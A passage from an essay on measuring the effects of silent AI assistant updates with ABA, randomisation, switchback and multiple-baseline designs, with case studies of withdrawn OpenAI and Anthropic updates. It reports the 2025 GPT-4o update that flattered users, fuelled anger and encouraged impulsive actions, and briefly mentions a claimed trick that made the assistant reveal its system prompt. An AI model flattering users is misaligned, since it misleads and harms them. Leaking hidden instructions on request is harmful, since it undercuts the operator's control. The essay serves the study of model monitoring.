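| β₁ | Change per day during the baseline | 0 |
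| β₂ | Jump on day 11, compared with where the baseline was heading | 9 |
| β₃ | Change in the daily slope when the update arrives | 0 |
| β₄ | Jump on day 21, compared with where the B phase was heading | −9 |
| β₅ | Change in the daily slope at the rollback | 0 |

If the rollback undoes the whole effect, the line for A2 continues the line for A1. This requires β₅ = −β₃ and β₄ = −(β₂ + 10β₃).

Ten days are too few to estimate all this well. Noise can tilt a line fitted to ten points in either direction, and the resulting error is largest at the ends of the line, where the model measures the jump. With a daily standard deviation of 3 points and independent days, a plain comparison of A1 and B has a margin of error of 2.6 points. Giving each phase its own slope raises the margin for β₂ to 5.3 points, or to 7.7 if each phase lasts only five days. The true margins are wider because the analyst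 must also estimate the noise and the autocorrelation. Slopes and autocorrelation are also hard to tell apart in short series, as *Comparing the Bayesian Unknown Change-Point Model and Simulation Modeling Analysis* explains. Four rising days, for example, could come from a trend or from autocorrelation.

The choice of method can decide whether a change is statistically significant. Turner and colleagues reanalysed a study of hospital infections with 10 monthly measurements before a switch to bleach cleaning and 24 after it. Six ways of fitting the same model gave similar estimates of the immediate fall, between 0.37 and 0.44 infections per 1,000 patient-days, but their p-values ranged from 0.002 to 0.095. For series of 12 points or more, Turner and colleagues prefer restricted maximum likelihood, which reduces bias in estimates of noise and autocorrelation. For shorter series, they prefer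 ordinary least squares, which ignores autocorrelation.

A simpler model suits a thirty-day ABA record better:

Y(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂U(t) + ε(t),

where U(t) is 1 on days 11 to 20 and 0 on all other days. It has one slope for the whole record and one effect, which the rollback removes. When the two A phases are equally long, the slope costs no precision, because a steady trend lowers one A phase by as much as it raises the other. The margin for β₂ stays at 2.3 points. In an AB record, the same model has a margin of 5.3, because a trend and an update both make the later days higher. The return phase would thus be useful even if coinciding changes never happened. The price is that the model assumes a straight-line drift, a constant effect and no carryover. For a fixed snapshot, even the slope may be unnecessary, since Tschisgale and Wulff found no overall drift in almost three months.

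### Reading the graph by eye

Single-case researchers have traditionally relied on *visual analysis*. They plot every measurement and judge whether the level, trend or spread changes at the boundaries between phases. In the invented example, the daily rates would form three bands with little overlap, so almost anyone could see the change without a test.

Experts disagree about less obvious graphs. In *Machine learning to analyze single‐case graphs*, Lanovaz and Hranchuk (2021) gave five expert raters 1,024 simulated AB graphs, and the raters agreed with each other on 75% of them, on average. The two raters in *How Many Tiers Do We Need?* agreed more often, 87% of the time. One saw an effect in 5% of the series that had none and found 89% of the real effects, while the other had a false-positive rate of 2% and found 69%. The dual-criteria method, which extends the baseline's average and trend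 into the next phase and counts the points beyond both lines, had a false-positive rate of 9% and found 74% of the effects. Visual judgement can therefore perform about as well as a simple rule, but results vary between raters, and one of these two missed nearly three times as many effects as the other.

Autocorrelation misleads the eye as well, because a run of similar days looks like a change of level. But a graph can show things that a model with one coefficient would average away, such as a jump two days after the release or a single extreme day that accounts for most of the effect. Newland and Slocum, in *Single Case Experimental Design Conference*, report that speakers at a 2025 meeting on these methods discussed visual and statistical analysis together, and that the meeting gave a lot of attention to when each statistical method applies. Someone observing an assistant can sensibly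 use both kinds of analysis, provided they choose the test before seeing the graph.

### Counting the possible dates

A *randomisation test* does not need a model of how scores vary from day to day. The experimenter lists every schedule that the study could follow, picks one at random and follows it. Afterwards, the experimenter calculates the effect for the real schedule, then recalculates it from the same scores for every other schedule on the list. If the update does nothing, the scores would have been the same under any schedule, so the real schedule is no more likely than the others to give a large effect. The p-value is the share of all schedules on the list, including the real one, that give an effect at least as large as the real schedule's.

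In a thirty-day AB study with at least five days in each phase, the B phase can start on any day from 6 to 26, which gives 21 possible start dates. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so even an enormous effect only just passes the usual 5% threshold and cannot pass a 1% threshold.

An ABA study needs two dates, one for the start of the B phase and one for the start of the return phase. If B starts on day 6, the return phase can start on any day from 11 to 26, which gives 16 choices. If B starts on day 7, there are 15 choices, and so on down to a single choice when B starts on day 21. The total is 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/136, or 0.007. *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* gives a general formula for the number of schedules. With *N* measurements, *k* changes of phase and at least *n* measurements in each phase,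 it is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *N* − *n*(*k* + 1) + *k*.

| Design over thirty days | Possible schedules | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 21 | 0.048 |
| ABA | 136 | 0.007 |
| ABAB | 286 | 0.003 |
| Coin toss every day | about 1.07 billion | about one in a billion |

The same article applies the test to an ABAB study of a woman with a brain injury, whose therapists measured how well she performed tasks on 24 occasions. With at least three measurements required in each phase, there were 455 possible schedules. The schedule actually used gave the largest effect, so p = 1/455, or about 0.002.

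A real effect does not always give the smallest possible p-value. Suppose the invented assistant agrees with only 18% of the statements on day 20, while the phase averages stay the same. A schedule that moves that day into the return phase gives a slightly larger difference between the B days and the A days than the real schedule does, 9.05 points instead of 9, so the p-value is at least 2/136. Randomisation tests can also miss small effects, as *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments* notes, although they control the false positive rate without assumptions about the distribution of the scores.

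### Why a provider's dates do not qualify

The test is valid only if the dates were chosen at random. According to *Power of a randomization test*, the researcher must fix the range of possible dates beforehand and draw from it so that every combination is equally likely. Sidman recommended waiting until the baseline looks stable before starting the treatment, which breaks this rule. A provider could follow Sidman's advice and keep the test valid by waiting for a stable baseline and then drawing the release date at random from the following three weeks.

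Providers do not normally choose dates this way. They release an update when it is ready, and perhaps never at a weekend. The rollback date is a bigger problem because it may depend on the scores. In the earlier example of the news story, a temporary rise in the rate led the provider to withdraw an update that had not caused it. If such a rise begins at about the time of the release, the highest part of the record falls between the release and the rollback. If no other pair of dates gives as large a difference, the test gives p = 1/136 even though the update had no effect.

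Bojinov and Shephard (2017), in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, developed exact tests for a single unit observed over time, partly to analyse an experiment in which a hedge fund randomly assigned its orders to human traders or computer algorithms for a year. The chance of receiving a treatment may depend on earlier results, as long as the experimenter knows that chance. For example, a provider could decide to toss a coin after any day when the rate exceeds 20%, and roll back the update if the coin lands heads. An analyst who knows this rule can simulate the schedules that the coin could have produced and test against those. But if the provider always rolls back when the rate exceeds 20%, the chance is always 0 or 1, and there is no alternative schedule to compare with. If managers decide in a meeting, the chance is unknown, so the analyst can't simulate the alternatives.

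An outside observer can still calculate the 1/136 figure for a real rollback. It is a useful measure of how closely the jump in the scores matches the dates, but it is not the probability that a harmless update would have produced such a record.

### Both versions at the same time

If both versions are accessible, randomly assigning requests to the old or the new one is better than comparing phases. A provider can do this with incoming requests in an *A/B test*, the standard experiment in the software industry. OpenAI ran one on a GPT-4o update before releasing it, and later withdrew the update. An outsider with access to both snapshots can randomly assign probes in the same way.

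Because both versions run at once, a looser classifier, a busy afternoon or a stricter judge affects both sets of answers alike, as long as both sets go through the same classifier and judge. The experiment also measures the old version on the same dates as the new one, so there is no need to assume that the old version would have scored the same on other dates. Each request is randomly assigned to a version separately, so 6,000 requests give 6,000 assignments. With rates of 12% and 21%, the margin of error is 1.9 points. A similar margin was too small for the ABA record, but random assignment justifies it here.

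With probes, the observer can improve the comparison further by sending each one to both versions within the same minute, in random order. The answers are then also paired, and an afternoon is long enough to collect thousands of them.

Live traffic is more complicated because requests can affect each other. If both versions read the same saved notes about a user, the new version's notes will influence the old version's answers. Assigning each account to one version by coin toss prevents this, but the independent unit is then the account instead of the request. Some effects also spread between users. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, give the example of a ride-hailing company that tries a new pricing algorithm on some of its drivers. Those drivers change their behaviour, which changes the behaviour of drivers still on the old prices,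 so the difference between the groups is not the effect of moving everyone to the new prices.

### Switching the whole system by chance

The remedy is a *switchback experiment*, in which the company runs the whole system on one version for a block of time, such as an hour or a day, then tosses a coin to choose the version for the next block. In the ABA record, the provider loosened the classifier on day 11 and tightened it again on day 21, so the looser setting coincided exactly with the update. With a coin toss every day, about five of those ten days would use the old version and five the new, so on average the classifier change would not bias the comparison. The switchback gives better protection against such coincidences, but its precision over thirty days is much the same as before, with a margin of about 2.1 points if the daily standard deviation is 3.

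Bojinov and colleagues make two main assumptions. *No anticipation* means today's score does not depend on which version will run tomorrow. Probes in fresh sessions satisfy this automatically, but users may behave differently if they hear that a favourite version is about to disappear. *Limited carryover* means a version can affect scores for at most *m* periods after it stops running. They estimate the average difference in score between running the new version all the time and the old version all the time.

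Their estimator uses only the periods in which the same version has been running for that period and the *m* before it, and weights each score by the inverse of the chance of such a run. Let N(t) be 1 if the new version has run throughout that stretch and 0 if not, and let O(t) be the same for the old version. Over *T* periods,

estimate = 1/(T − m) × the sum, from t = m + 1 to T, of Y(t)N(t)/P(N(t) = 1) − Y(t)O(t)/P(O(t) = 1).

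Suppose carryover lasts one day, the provider chooses the version by coin toss each day, and four days turn out new, new, old, old. Only days 2 and 4 follow a day on the same version, so only their scores are used. Two given days have a 1/4 chance of both being new and a 1/4 chance of both being old, so each of these scores is multiplied by 4. With rates of 21% on the new version and 12% on the old, the estimate is (4 × 21 − 4 × 12)/3 = 12 points, although the true effect is 9. The estimator is unbiased, since its average over all 16 possible sequences is 9, but a single short experiment can give an estimate far from that. Four new days in a row would give 84 points. Subtracting a number fixed beforehand, such as the rate in an earlier baseline, from every score keeps the estimator unbiased and reduces this variation.

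### Choosing the length of a block

Switching less often leaves more periods free of carryover but allows fewer coin tosses. Bojinov and colleagues prove that, for the worst case, the coin should be fair and the best interval between tosses equals the length of the carryover, with double-length blocks at the beginning and end. The provider should therefore toss every two hours if carryover lasts two hours, and in every period if there is none.

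The provider has to know *m*, at least roughly. Bojinov and colleagues simulated an effect of 3 units with a carryover of two periods. Assuming three periods still gave the right answer on average, though with about 50% more variance. Assuming one period gave an average estimate of 2, which is a third too low. Overestimating *m* is therefore safer than underestimating it. Bojinov and colleagues suggest that an experiment to estimate *m* from data should last more than 100 times as long as the carryover. Liu and Zhong developed a test for whether carryover lasts longer than a proposed limit, but they caution that finding no carryover beyond the limit does not prove the limit is long enough.

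For probes in fresh sessions, carryover should be close to zero, so the observer can switch as often as they like. Carryover from saved notes and users' habits may last for weeks. If it lasts two weeks, a thirty-day experiment has room for only about two coin tosses, too few for any statistical method to give a useful result.

Habits also fade gradually instead of stopping after *m* days. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, study carryover that shrinks exponentially. In an ordinary switchback, the error then falls in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times without carryover. Discarding the measurements just after each switch brings the rate almost to what it would be without carryover. Their method does not cover effects that build up or persist, as might happen if an update permanently taught people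 to expect agreement. Their estimate also applies only to the period of the experiment, so applying a December result to July takes a further assumption.

The switches should also be irregular. If a provider alternates versions every twelve hours, the new version might always run by day and the old one by night, and any daily rhythm would look like an effect of the update. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) analyses this problem and recommends blocks of random length. A provider with several separate groups of users can also randomly choose the version for each group in each block. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops this extension, which gives more assignments in the same number of days. It differs from simply comparing an updated system with some other system because the versions are assigned at random.

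### When an ABA record is still worth having

An ABA study is unnecessary for comparing how two model versions answer a fixed set of requests if both are available as snapshots. Randomly assigning requests to the two versions during the same period is faster and needs fewer assumptions. The same is true for a provider that can run the complete old and new systems side by side, each with its own system prompt, classifiers, router and tools.

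An outsider usually cannot randomise between the old and new versions of a chatbot, because API snapshots leave out its system prompt, routing and saved memory. An ABA record of the public assistant covers all three as users received them. If the chatbot still lists the old model in its menu, the outsider can randomise between the models there, but the old model may now be running with the new system prompt.

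Some effects also appear only when everyone has the update. Suppose the new version needs more computing power, and at full scale the provider starts sending some requests to a smaller model. An A/B test on 1% of users would not put enough load on the system to trigger this. It also would not show what happens when users discuss the change and copy each other's ways of working around it. A switchback with long blocks could capture both effects, but few companies would want to switch the whole public assistant back and forth for months. A single release and rollback may therefore be the only evidence of such effects.

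An outsider with access to both snapshots can run the two studies together. Suppose the ABA record of the chatbot shows a rise of 9 points, and the snapshots, tested at the same time with the same probes and judge, differ by 8 points. The model then probably accounts for most of the rise, rather than some other change that coincided with the update. If the snapshots differ by only 1 point, the other 8 must come from something the snapshots leave out. This could be a new system prompt released with the update, which would still make the update as shipped responsible, or a separate change to a classifier, which would not. The outsider would need the provider's records to tell which it was.

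## Real updates that were later withdrawn

Real episodes are messier than the invented example. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 was fully live for about three days. Three episodes at Anthropic involved changes that reached only some requests, were made and reversed within two days, or overlapped. In each case the company later gave dates and at least a partial explanation, so we can ask what an outside ABA record would have shown and, for the two most recent episodes, what outsiders actually recorded.

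### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI started releasing the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

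| Period | Model | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 23 April | Old | Old |
| 24–25 April | Mixture, during rollout | Old |
| 26 April to late 27 April | New | Old |
| Late 27 April to 28 April | New | Revised |
| 28–29 April | Mixture, during rollback | Revised |
| From about 29 April | Old | Not stated |

An observer who treated 25 to 28 April as a single B phase would have mixed two prompts. Analysing the two periods separately could reveal more than a plain ABA record. Comparing Sunday afternoon with Monday morning would test the effect of the prompt change, since the new model was in place both times. If the revised prompt remained after the rollback, comparing Monday morning with Wednesday would test the effect of the model change. However, the new model ran with the revised prompt for less than a day before the rollback began, and OpenAI does not say which prompt the restored model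 received. The Decoder (2025) reported that the company was planning more short-term fixes that week, so the return phase may include other changes.

Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the updated assistant into revealing its system prompt. Repeating the trick after the rollback would have been one way to check which prompt was in use, although an assistant can make up its instructions when asked for them.

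The only two days with the new model, the old prompt and no rollout in progress were a Saturday and a Sunday. With a daily standard deviation of 3 points and ten ordinary days on either side, two days give a margin of error of about 4.4 points, which is small enough to detect a rise of 9 points. But the observer would need to compare that weekend with the ones before and after it, in case weekend answers differ from weekday ones.

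No one outside OpenAI seems to have measured the model's sycophancy in all three phases. Tim Duffy created the test syco-bench in response to the episode, according to VentureBeat, so it came too late to provide a baseline. After the rollback, Adler was still asking in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* whether the problem had gone away. In October 2025 Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o in the chat window was more sycophantic than ChatGPT-5, which averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. Without a figure from before 24 April, their result can't show whether GPT-4o had returned to its earlier level, and OpenAI may have changed the model again by then.

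Users' memories are a poor substitute for measurements. One person quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) remembered the April release as objective and versions after May as too agreeable, which is almost the opposite of what OpenAI's dates show.

Before the release, OpenAI had run a randomised A/B test with a small number of users, which gave misleadingly favourable results. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use, and users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy to weigh against the favourable results, and it released the update.

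The test compared the versions on how much users liked them, and the new version may really have won, so the result does not suggest that the randomisation failed. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the sycophancy may have caused the high ratings. If the company had kept the conversations, a judge could have scored both groups' answers for flattery afterwards, which would have given a randomised estimate of the missed effect. OpenAI does not mention such an analysis in its account.

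In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The longer account, published a few days later, lists changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

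This may be right, but the tests of individual changes are weak support for it. If those tests didn't measure sycophancy either, each change could have raised it a little, and the total could be the sum of those increases rather than an effect that appeared only in combination. To find out, OpenAI would have to train a version for every combination of changes, which means eight versions for three changes.

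The strongest claim the public record supports is that the update as shipped made GPT-4o more sycophantic. I have some confidence in this only because OpenAI had both versions to compare and had commercial reasons not to admit the fault.

 

The size of the effect is unknown because nobody has published sycophancy scores from before, during and after the update. Carryover is also possible, because memories saved that weekend could have kept influencing the restored model. The Decoder reported that the update changed how GPT-4o saved memories, and OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

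### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure faults from the company's first episode. Anthropic did not intend to change any model, but the faults still count as silent updates because they arrived with ordinary deployments that users knew nothing about.

| Fault | Model | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, worse from 29 August |
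| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25–28 August |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Faulty choice of tokens | Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August to 4 September |
| Faulty choice of tokens (suspected) | Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August to 12 September |

Anthropic also suspected the token fault in Sonnet 4. Engineers could not reproduce it there but rolled back the code as a precaution.

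The first fault sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, began misrouting more of them. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-ups to a misrouted request were likely to go to the same wrong server.

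Some invented numbers show what this does to one observer's record. Suppose Sonnet 4 completes 60% of coding tasks on the right servers and 40% on the wrong ones. With 16% of requests going astray, the average over all requests is

0.84 × 60 + 0.16 × 40 = 56.8%,

a fall of 3.2 points. If every user spends the day in one long session that stays on one server, 84 users in 100 see no change and 16 see their success rate fall by 20 points. Nobody's own experience matches the average. A user could even get a convincing ABA record without any change by the provider, by having one session on a right server, the next on a wrong one and a third on a right one.

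Anthropic reports that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. This suggests that the misrouting was concentrated in some users' sessions. If each request had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 500 requests would have had a 98% chance of being affected. The comparison is rough, since many people sent fewer requests or used other models, but it helps explain why some users were furious while others noticed nothing.

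If each probe is sent in a fresh session, each has its own chance of reaching a wrong server, so the observer's average approaches the overall one. A small effect is still hard to detect. At 0.8%, the invented fall is only 0.16 points, and an observer would need about 1.5 million answers in each phase to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At 16%, about 3,700 would be enough, but the share was that high for only an hour. The observer should therefore look at the spread of results across sessions as well as the average, because a few sessions in which nearly everything fails are easier to notice than a small fall in the average.

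Anthropic ended the first fault by repairing the routing, and its account doesn't mention reversing the load-balancing change. If that change stayed in place while quality recovered, an outsider would have ruled it out as a cause. But it had contributed by increasing the reach of a fault that previously affected roughly one request in 125, even though it would have been harmless without that fault. An outsider relying on the return phase can therefore wrongly rule out a lasting change that acted together with something the provider removed.

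The token fault was hard to study even for Anthropic's own engineers. They had rewritten the code that picks tokens and removed an older workaround that had been hiding a deeper bug. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

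Dates from a provider can also change. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed two resolved faults and dated the second from 26 August to 5 September. It did not include the corrupted output from Sonnet 4, which the later postmortem dates from 25 August. Anyone who set phase boundaries from the notice would have put an affected day in the baseline.

Opus 4.1 comes closest to a clean ABA sequence. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's exact times for the fault, from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August, which gives a B phase of 56.5 hours. An angry blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), claims that Opus 4.1 was bad outside those hours too. It also notes that Anthropic tightened Claude Code's usage limits on 28 August, the day the fault ended. New limits would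 not change the answer to a probe in a fresh session, but they could easily change how people worked and how they felt about the product.

The causal claims about particular faults are fairly strong because engineers traced the faults to specific code and settings. For the token fault, they also built a small program that reproduced the error. Sonnet 4's recovery adds little evidence, because Anthropic repaired two known faults in that model and rolled back a suspected third within three days, so the recovery cannot show how much each one mattered. An outsider could have learned more by sending the same probes to Sonnet 4 through Google's Vertex AI, where misrouting affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests and the other two faults did not occur.

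### Claude Code, January 2026

By January 2026 Marginlab, which has no connection with the large AI companies, was testing Claude Code every day. It started its tracker after reading Anthropic's postmortem. According to Marginlab's description of the method, quoted in Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the tracker always runs the latest release of Claude Code with the newest model on a selection of tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems. In January that meant 50 tasks a day with Claude Opus 4.5.

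At the end of the month, Marginlab reported that the pass rate had fallen from a baseline of 58% to 54% over 655 trials, a statistically significant drop. An Anthropic engineer replied that the company had introduced a fault in Claude Code's harness, the program around the model, on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. The numbers fit that explanation badly, although many readers would take the reply as confirmation.

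A fall of 4.1 points over 655 trials is about 27 lost passes. The fault was live for two or three daily runs, or 100 to 150 tasks. To account for all 27, it would have had to lower the pass rate by 27 points over two runs, to 31%, or by 18 points over three, to 40%. Marginlab reported a daily score of 50%, a fall of 8 points. Three days at that level would explain 12 of the 27 lost passes.

Chance could account for the other 15. If each task is an independent trial with a 58% chance of success, the number of passes in 655 trials has a standard deviation of about 12.6. Chance could also explain a daily score of 50%, which means 25 passes instead of the expected 29. An unchanged assistant would do that badly about one day in six, and the 8-point drop is smaller than Marginlab's own single-day threshold of 14 points.

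The monthly result was only narrowly significant. The fall was 4.1 points, and with 655 trials the 95% margin of error is about 3.8 points if the baseline of 58% is exact. But Marginlab estimated the baseline too. If that estimate rested on another 655 trials, the margin for the difference would be 5.4 points, which is larger than the fall. These margins may be somewhat too wide if the tracker repeated the same tasks, because tasks that always pass or always fail add no day-to-day noise. Even so, the record is compatible both with a fault that did moderate harm for two days and with one that did no harm to performance on these tasks.

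Marginlab always tests the newest model, so its Opus 4.5 series ended once Opus 4.6 was released, which had happened by 9 February. That left a return phase of at most eleven days, from 29 January to 8 February, in which to show a recovery. The 550 tasks run in that time would give a margin of error of 4.1 points, the same size as the fall, so even a full recovery would be at the limit of what they could detect. Always testing the newest model makes sense for telling customers how the current product performs, but it cuts the return phase short whenever a new model arrives.

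The tracker later reported token counts, running time and the number of tool calls as well as pass rates, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. A harness fault might show up more clearly in these measures, for instance if the assistant needed twice as many tool calls to complete the same tasks. For January, the strongest claim is that Anthropic introduced and removed a fault on the dates it gave. Marginlab's scores are weak evidence of how the fault affected performance.

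### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic gives separate dates for the three changes that caused the complaints of spring 2026: lower reasoning effort, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and a prompt line about short answers.

| Dates in 2026 | Lower effort | Deleted reasoning | Short-answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | – | – | – |
| 4–25 March | Live | – | – |
| 26 March–6 April | Live | Live | – |
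| 7–9 April | – | Live | – |
| 10–15 April | – | – | – |
| 16–19 April | – | – | Live |
| From 20 April | – | – | – |

The staggered dates separate the first two changes quite well, because they created periods with neither change, each change alone, and both together. Someone who looked only at complaints would have seen one long slump. In an invented example, a user's sessions succeed 60% of the time before 4 March, then 56% with lower effort alone, 50% with both lower effort and the bug, 54% with the bug alone, and 60% again from 10 April. Lower effort reduces success by 4 percentage points both without the bug (60 − 56) and with it (54 − 50), so in this example the two changes did not make each other worse.

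In the real periods, only three days had the bug without the lower effort. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a tracker that ran each task from start to finish would probably have missed it. The first change did not affect users who had set the effort to high themselves. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) also reports outages and lower usage caps at peak hours. Opus 4.7 arrived on 16 April, the same day as the short-answer line.

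Anthropic's staff had trouble seeing the bug, partly because many of them used different builds from the public (InfoQ, 2026). Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to detect. One, which ran only inside the company, concerned how messages queued. The other changed how Claude Code displayed its reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public build. In this case, a change that coincided with the bug hid its effect rather than producing a similar one.

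### How Anthropic found the prompt line

In the short-answer line, Anthropic told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, saw no decline on its chosen evaluations, and released it. Engineers found the 3% drop only after the complaints, when they removed prompt lines one at a time, a method called *ablation*. They found it mainly because the ablation included more kinds of task than the earlier tests. Restricting what the model writes between tool calls may do some harm on long problems but none on short ones, and an evaluation made up of short problems would miss that harm.

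The drop could be a false alarm. Anthropic does not say how many evaluations it ran, and with enough of them, one will show a drop by luck. If there were 20, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64%. But the same evaluation showed the drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If the two models' errors were independent, the chance that any of the 20 would give a false alarm for both would be only about 5%. Both models attempted the same tasks, so their errors were probably not fully independent, and the true figure is probably between 5% and 64%.

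Removing one line at a time can also miss harmful lines. Anthropic says the line hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, and the ablation measured its effect with those changes in place. But if two lines had each been enough to make Claude too terse, removing either one alone would have changed nothing. Engineers would have had to remove both together to find the problem.

An outsider running 50 tasks a day could not have found a 3-point drop. The line was live for about four days, or 200 tasks, which gives a margin of error of 6.6 points at a pass rate of 65%. For an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, an observer would need about 4,000 tasks, or 80 days of runs, with each version of the prompt. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives roughly similar figures for the tracker's later thresholds, at 13.8 points for 50 tasks, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for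 1,400.

### What outsiders measured that spring

Brown, in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, reports typical pass rates on SWE-Bench-Pro of about 54% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Opus 4.7, and attributes the jump to a better model. However, Anthropic's default effort level was also higher for Opus 4.7 (xhigh) than for its other models, which it set to high from 7 April. If Brown tested at the default, some of the 11-point gain may have come from the extra reasoning. Brown also sells a service for switching between models, so he has an interest in showing that models drift.

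The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ reports that she found Claude reasoning less deeply and shifting from researching a problem first to editing code first. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the logs might account for part of the apparent change. He said an interface change had stopped Claude Code from showing its reasoning, and the stored transcripts no longer contained it, although the model was reasoning as before.

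This changed how reasoning was measured partway through the period Laurenzo was studying, and could make reasoning seem to disappear. It less easily explains the move towards editing first, which shows in the tool calls. Cherny also accepted that two real changes would have affected the depth of reasoning. From 9 February, Opus 4.6 set its own thinking time, and from 3 March (Anthropic later gave 4 March) it ran at medium effort. Laurenzo's analysis put most of the decline before the end of February, so medium effort came too late to have caused that part. If the decline was real, the February change is the more likely cause, but it is not among the three faults in Anthropic's account.

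Other figures from the time are harder to use. Nolan cites Dave Kennedy of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but she gives no dates or method. She also cites Veracode, another security firm, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. That comparison provides almost no evidence about the spring's decline, because Anthropic's three changes affected neither of the older models.

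For each of the three changes, Anthropic's evidence supports a claim about a particular part of the product. Its engineers could run Claude Code at both effort levels, find the bug in the code, and test the prompt with and without one line. Nobody has established how much of the users' bad experience the three changes explain together. Outsiders had no stable product to measure. Claude Code's changelog lists new releases on 17 and 18 April, within the four days when the short-answer line was live.

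Anthropic has promised to introduce risky changes more gradually. This should help it catch faults earlier, but it will also blur the phase boundaries for anyone measuring from outside. The changelog is also incomplete. In July 2026 Thariq, an engineer on the Claude Code team, apologised for changing how the assistant's tool for asking users questions behaved. He had wanted to stop the tool from holding up long jobs, and he admitted that the change should have been optional and listed in the changelog. An observer who relied on the changelog would have counted the days before and after the change as one phase.

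## Comparing systems that were measured at different times

A provider that has withdrawn an update from its assistant rarely restores it, so an observer of that assistant usually cannot check whether the effect repeats. Other systems may allow that check. If the same update reaches three products on three different dates, and each product starts agreeing with more false statements when it receives the update, an unrelated event is a much less plausible explanation. Psychologists call this a *multiple-baseline design*, in which several series of measurements each have their own baseline and their own start date for the change.

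Baer, Wolf and Risley described the multiple-baseline design in 1968, alongside the reversal technique, for treatments that can't be reversed or that nobody would want to reverse. It has since become the usual choice. *Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple-Baseline Design Variations* (Slocum, Pinkelman and colleagues, 2022) cites a review in which multiple baselines, alone or combined with other designs, made up 79% of the single-case literature.

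### Same dates or separate windows

In a *concurrent* design, the researcher measures every series over the same dates. Slocum and colleagues' strict definition requires every series to have its first session before any has its second, and so on to the end. In a *non-concurrent* design, each series has its own measurement period, and these periods need not overlap.

Watson and Workman proposed the non-concurrent version in 1981. Clients with the same problem seldom arrive at a school or mental health centre at the same time, so their design let each client begin on arrival and gave clients baselines of different lengths. Hayes independently made a similar proposal that year for therapists in ordinary practice. Staggered arrival is still a reason to use this design. In *Developmentally Tailored Telehealth-Delivered Cognitive-Behavioural Therapy for Adolescents with Body Dysmorphic Disorder*,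 researchers took on 16 young people as they enrolled and randomly assigned each a baseline of one, two or three weeks.

For assistants, the series might be different models, different products built on one model, or one product in different regions. Suppose the provider in the invented example adds its update to three products over the course of a year, and the observer probes each product for ten days before it gets the update and ten days after.

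| Series | Baseline | Update arrives | Measurement ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 1–10 March | 11 March | 20 March |
| Coding assistant | 1–10 June | 11 June | 20 June |
| Office assistant | 1–10 September | 11 September | 20 September |

This study is non-concurrent. To make it concurrent, the observer would have to probe all three products every day from 1 March to 20 September.

The series repeat a test only if the treatment is the same each time. If three rival companies each release their own update and agreement rises after all three, the observer has learned something about a type of update, such as those that train on users' ratings. The second and third rises are little evidence of whether the first company's update caused the first rise, and a flat third series would not be evidence against that cause. Regions make the cleanest series because a provider that releases one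 update country by country repeats the same treatment on nearly the same product.

### What a repeated effect rules out

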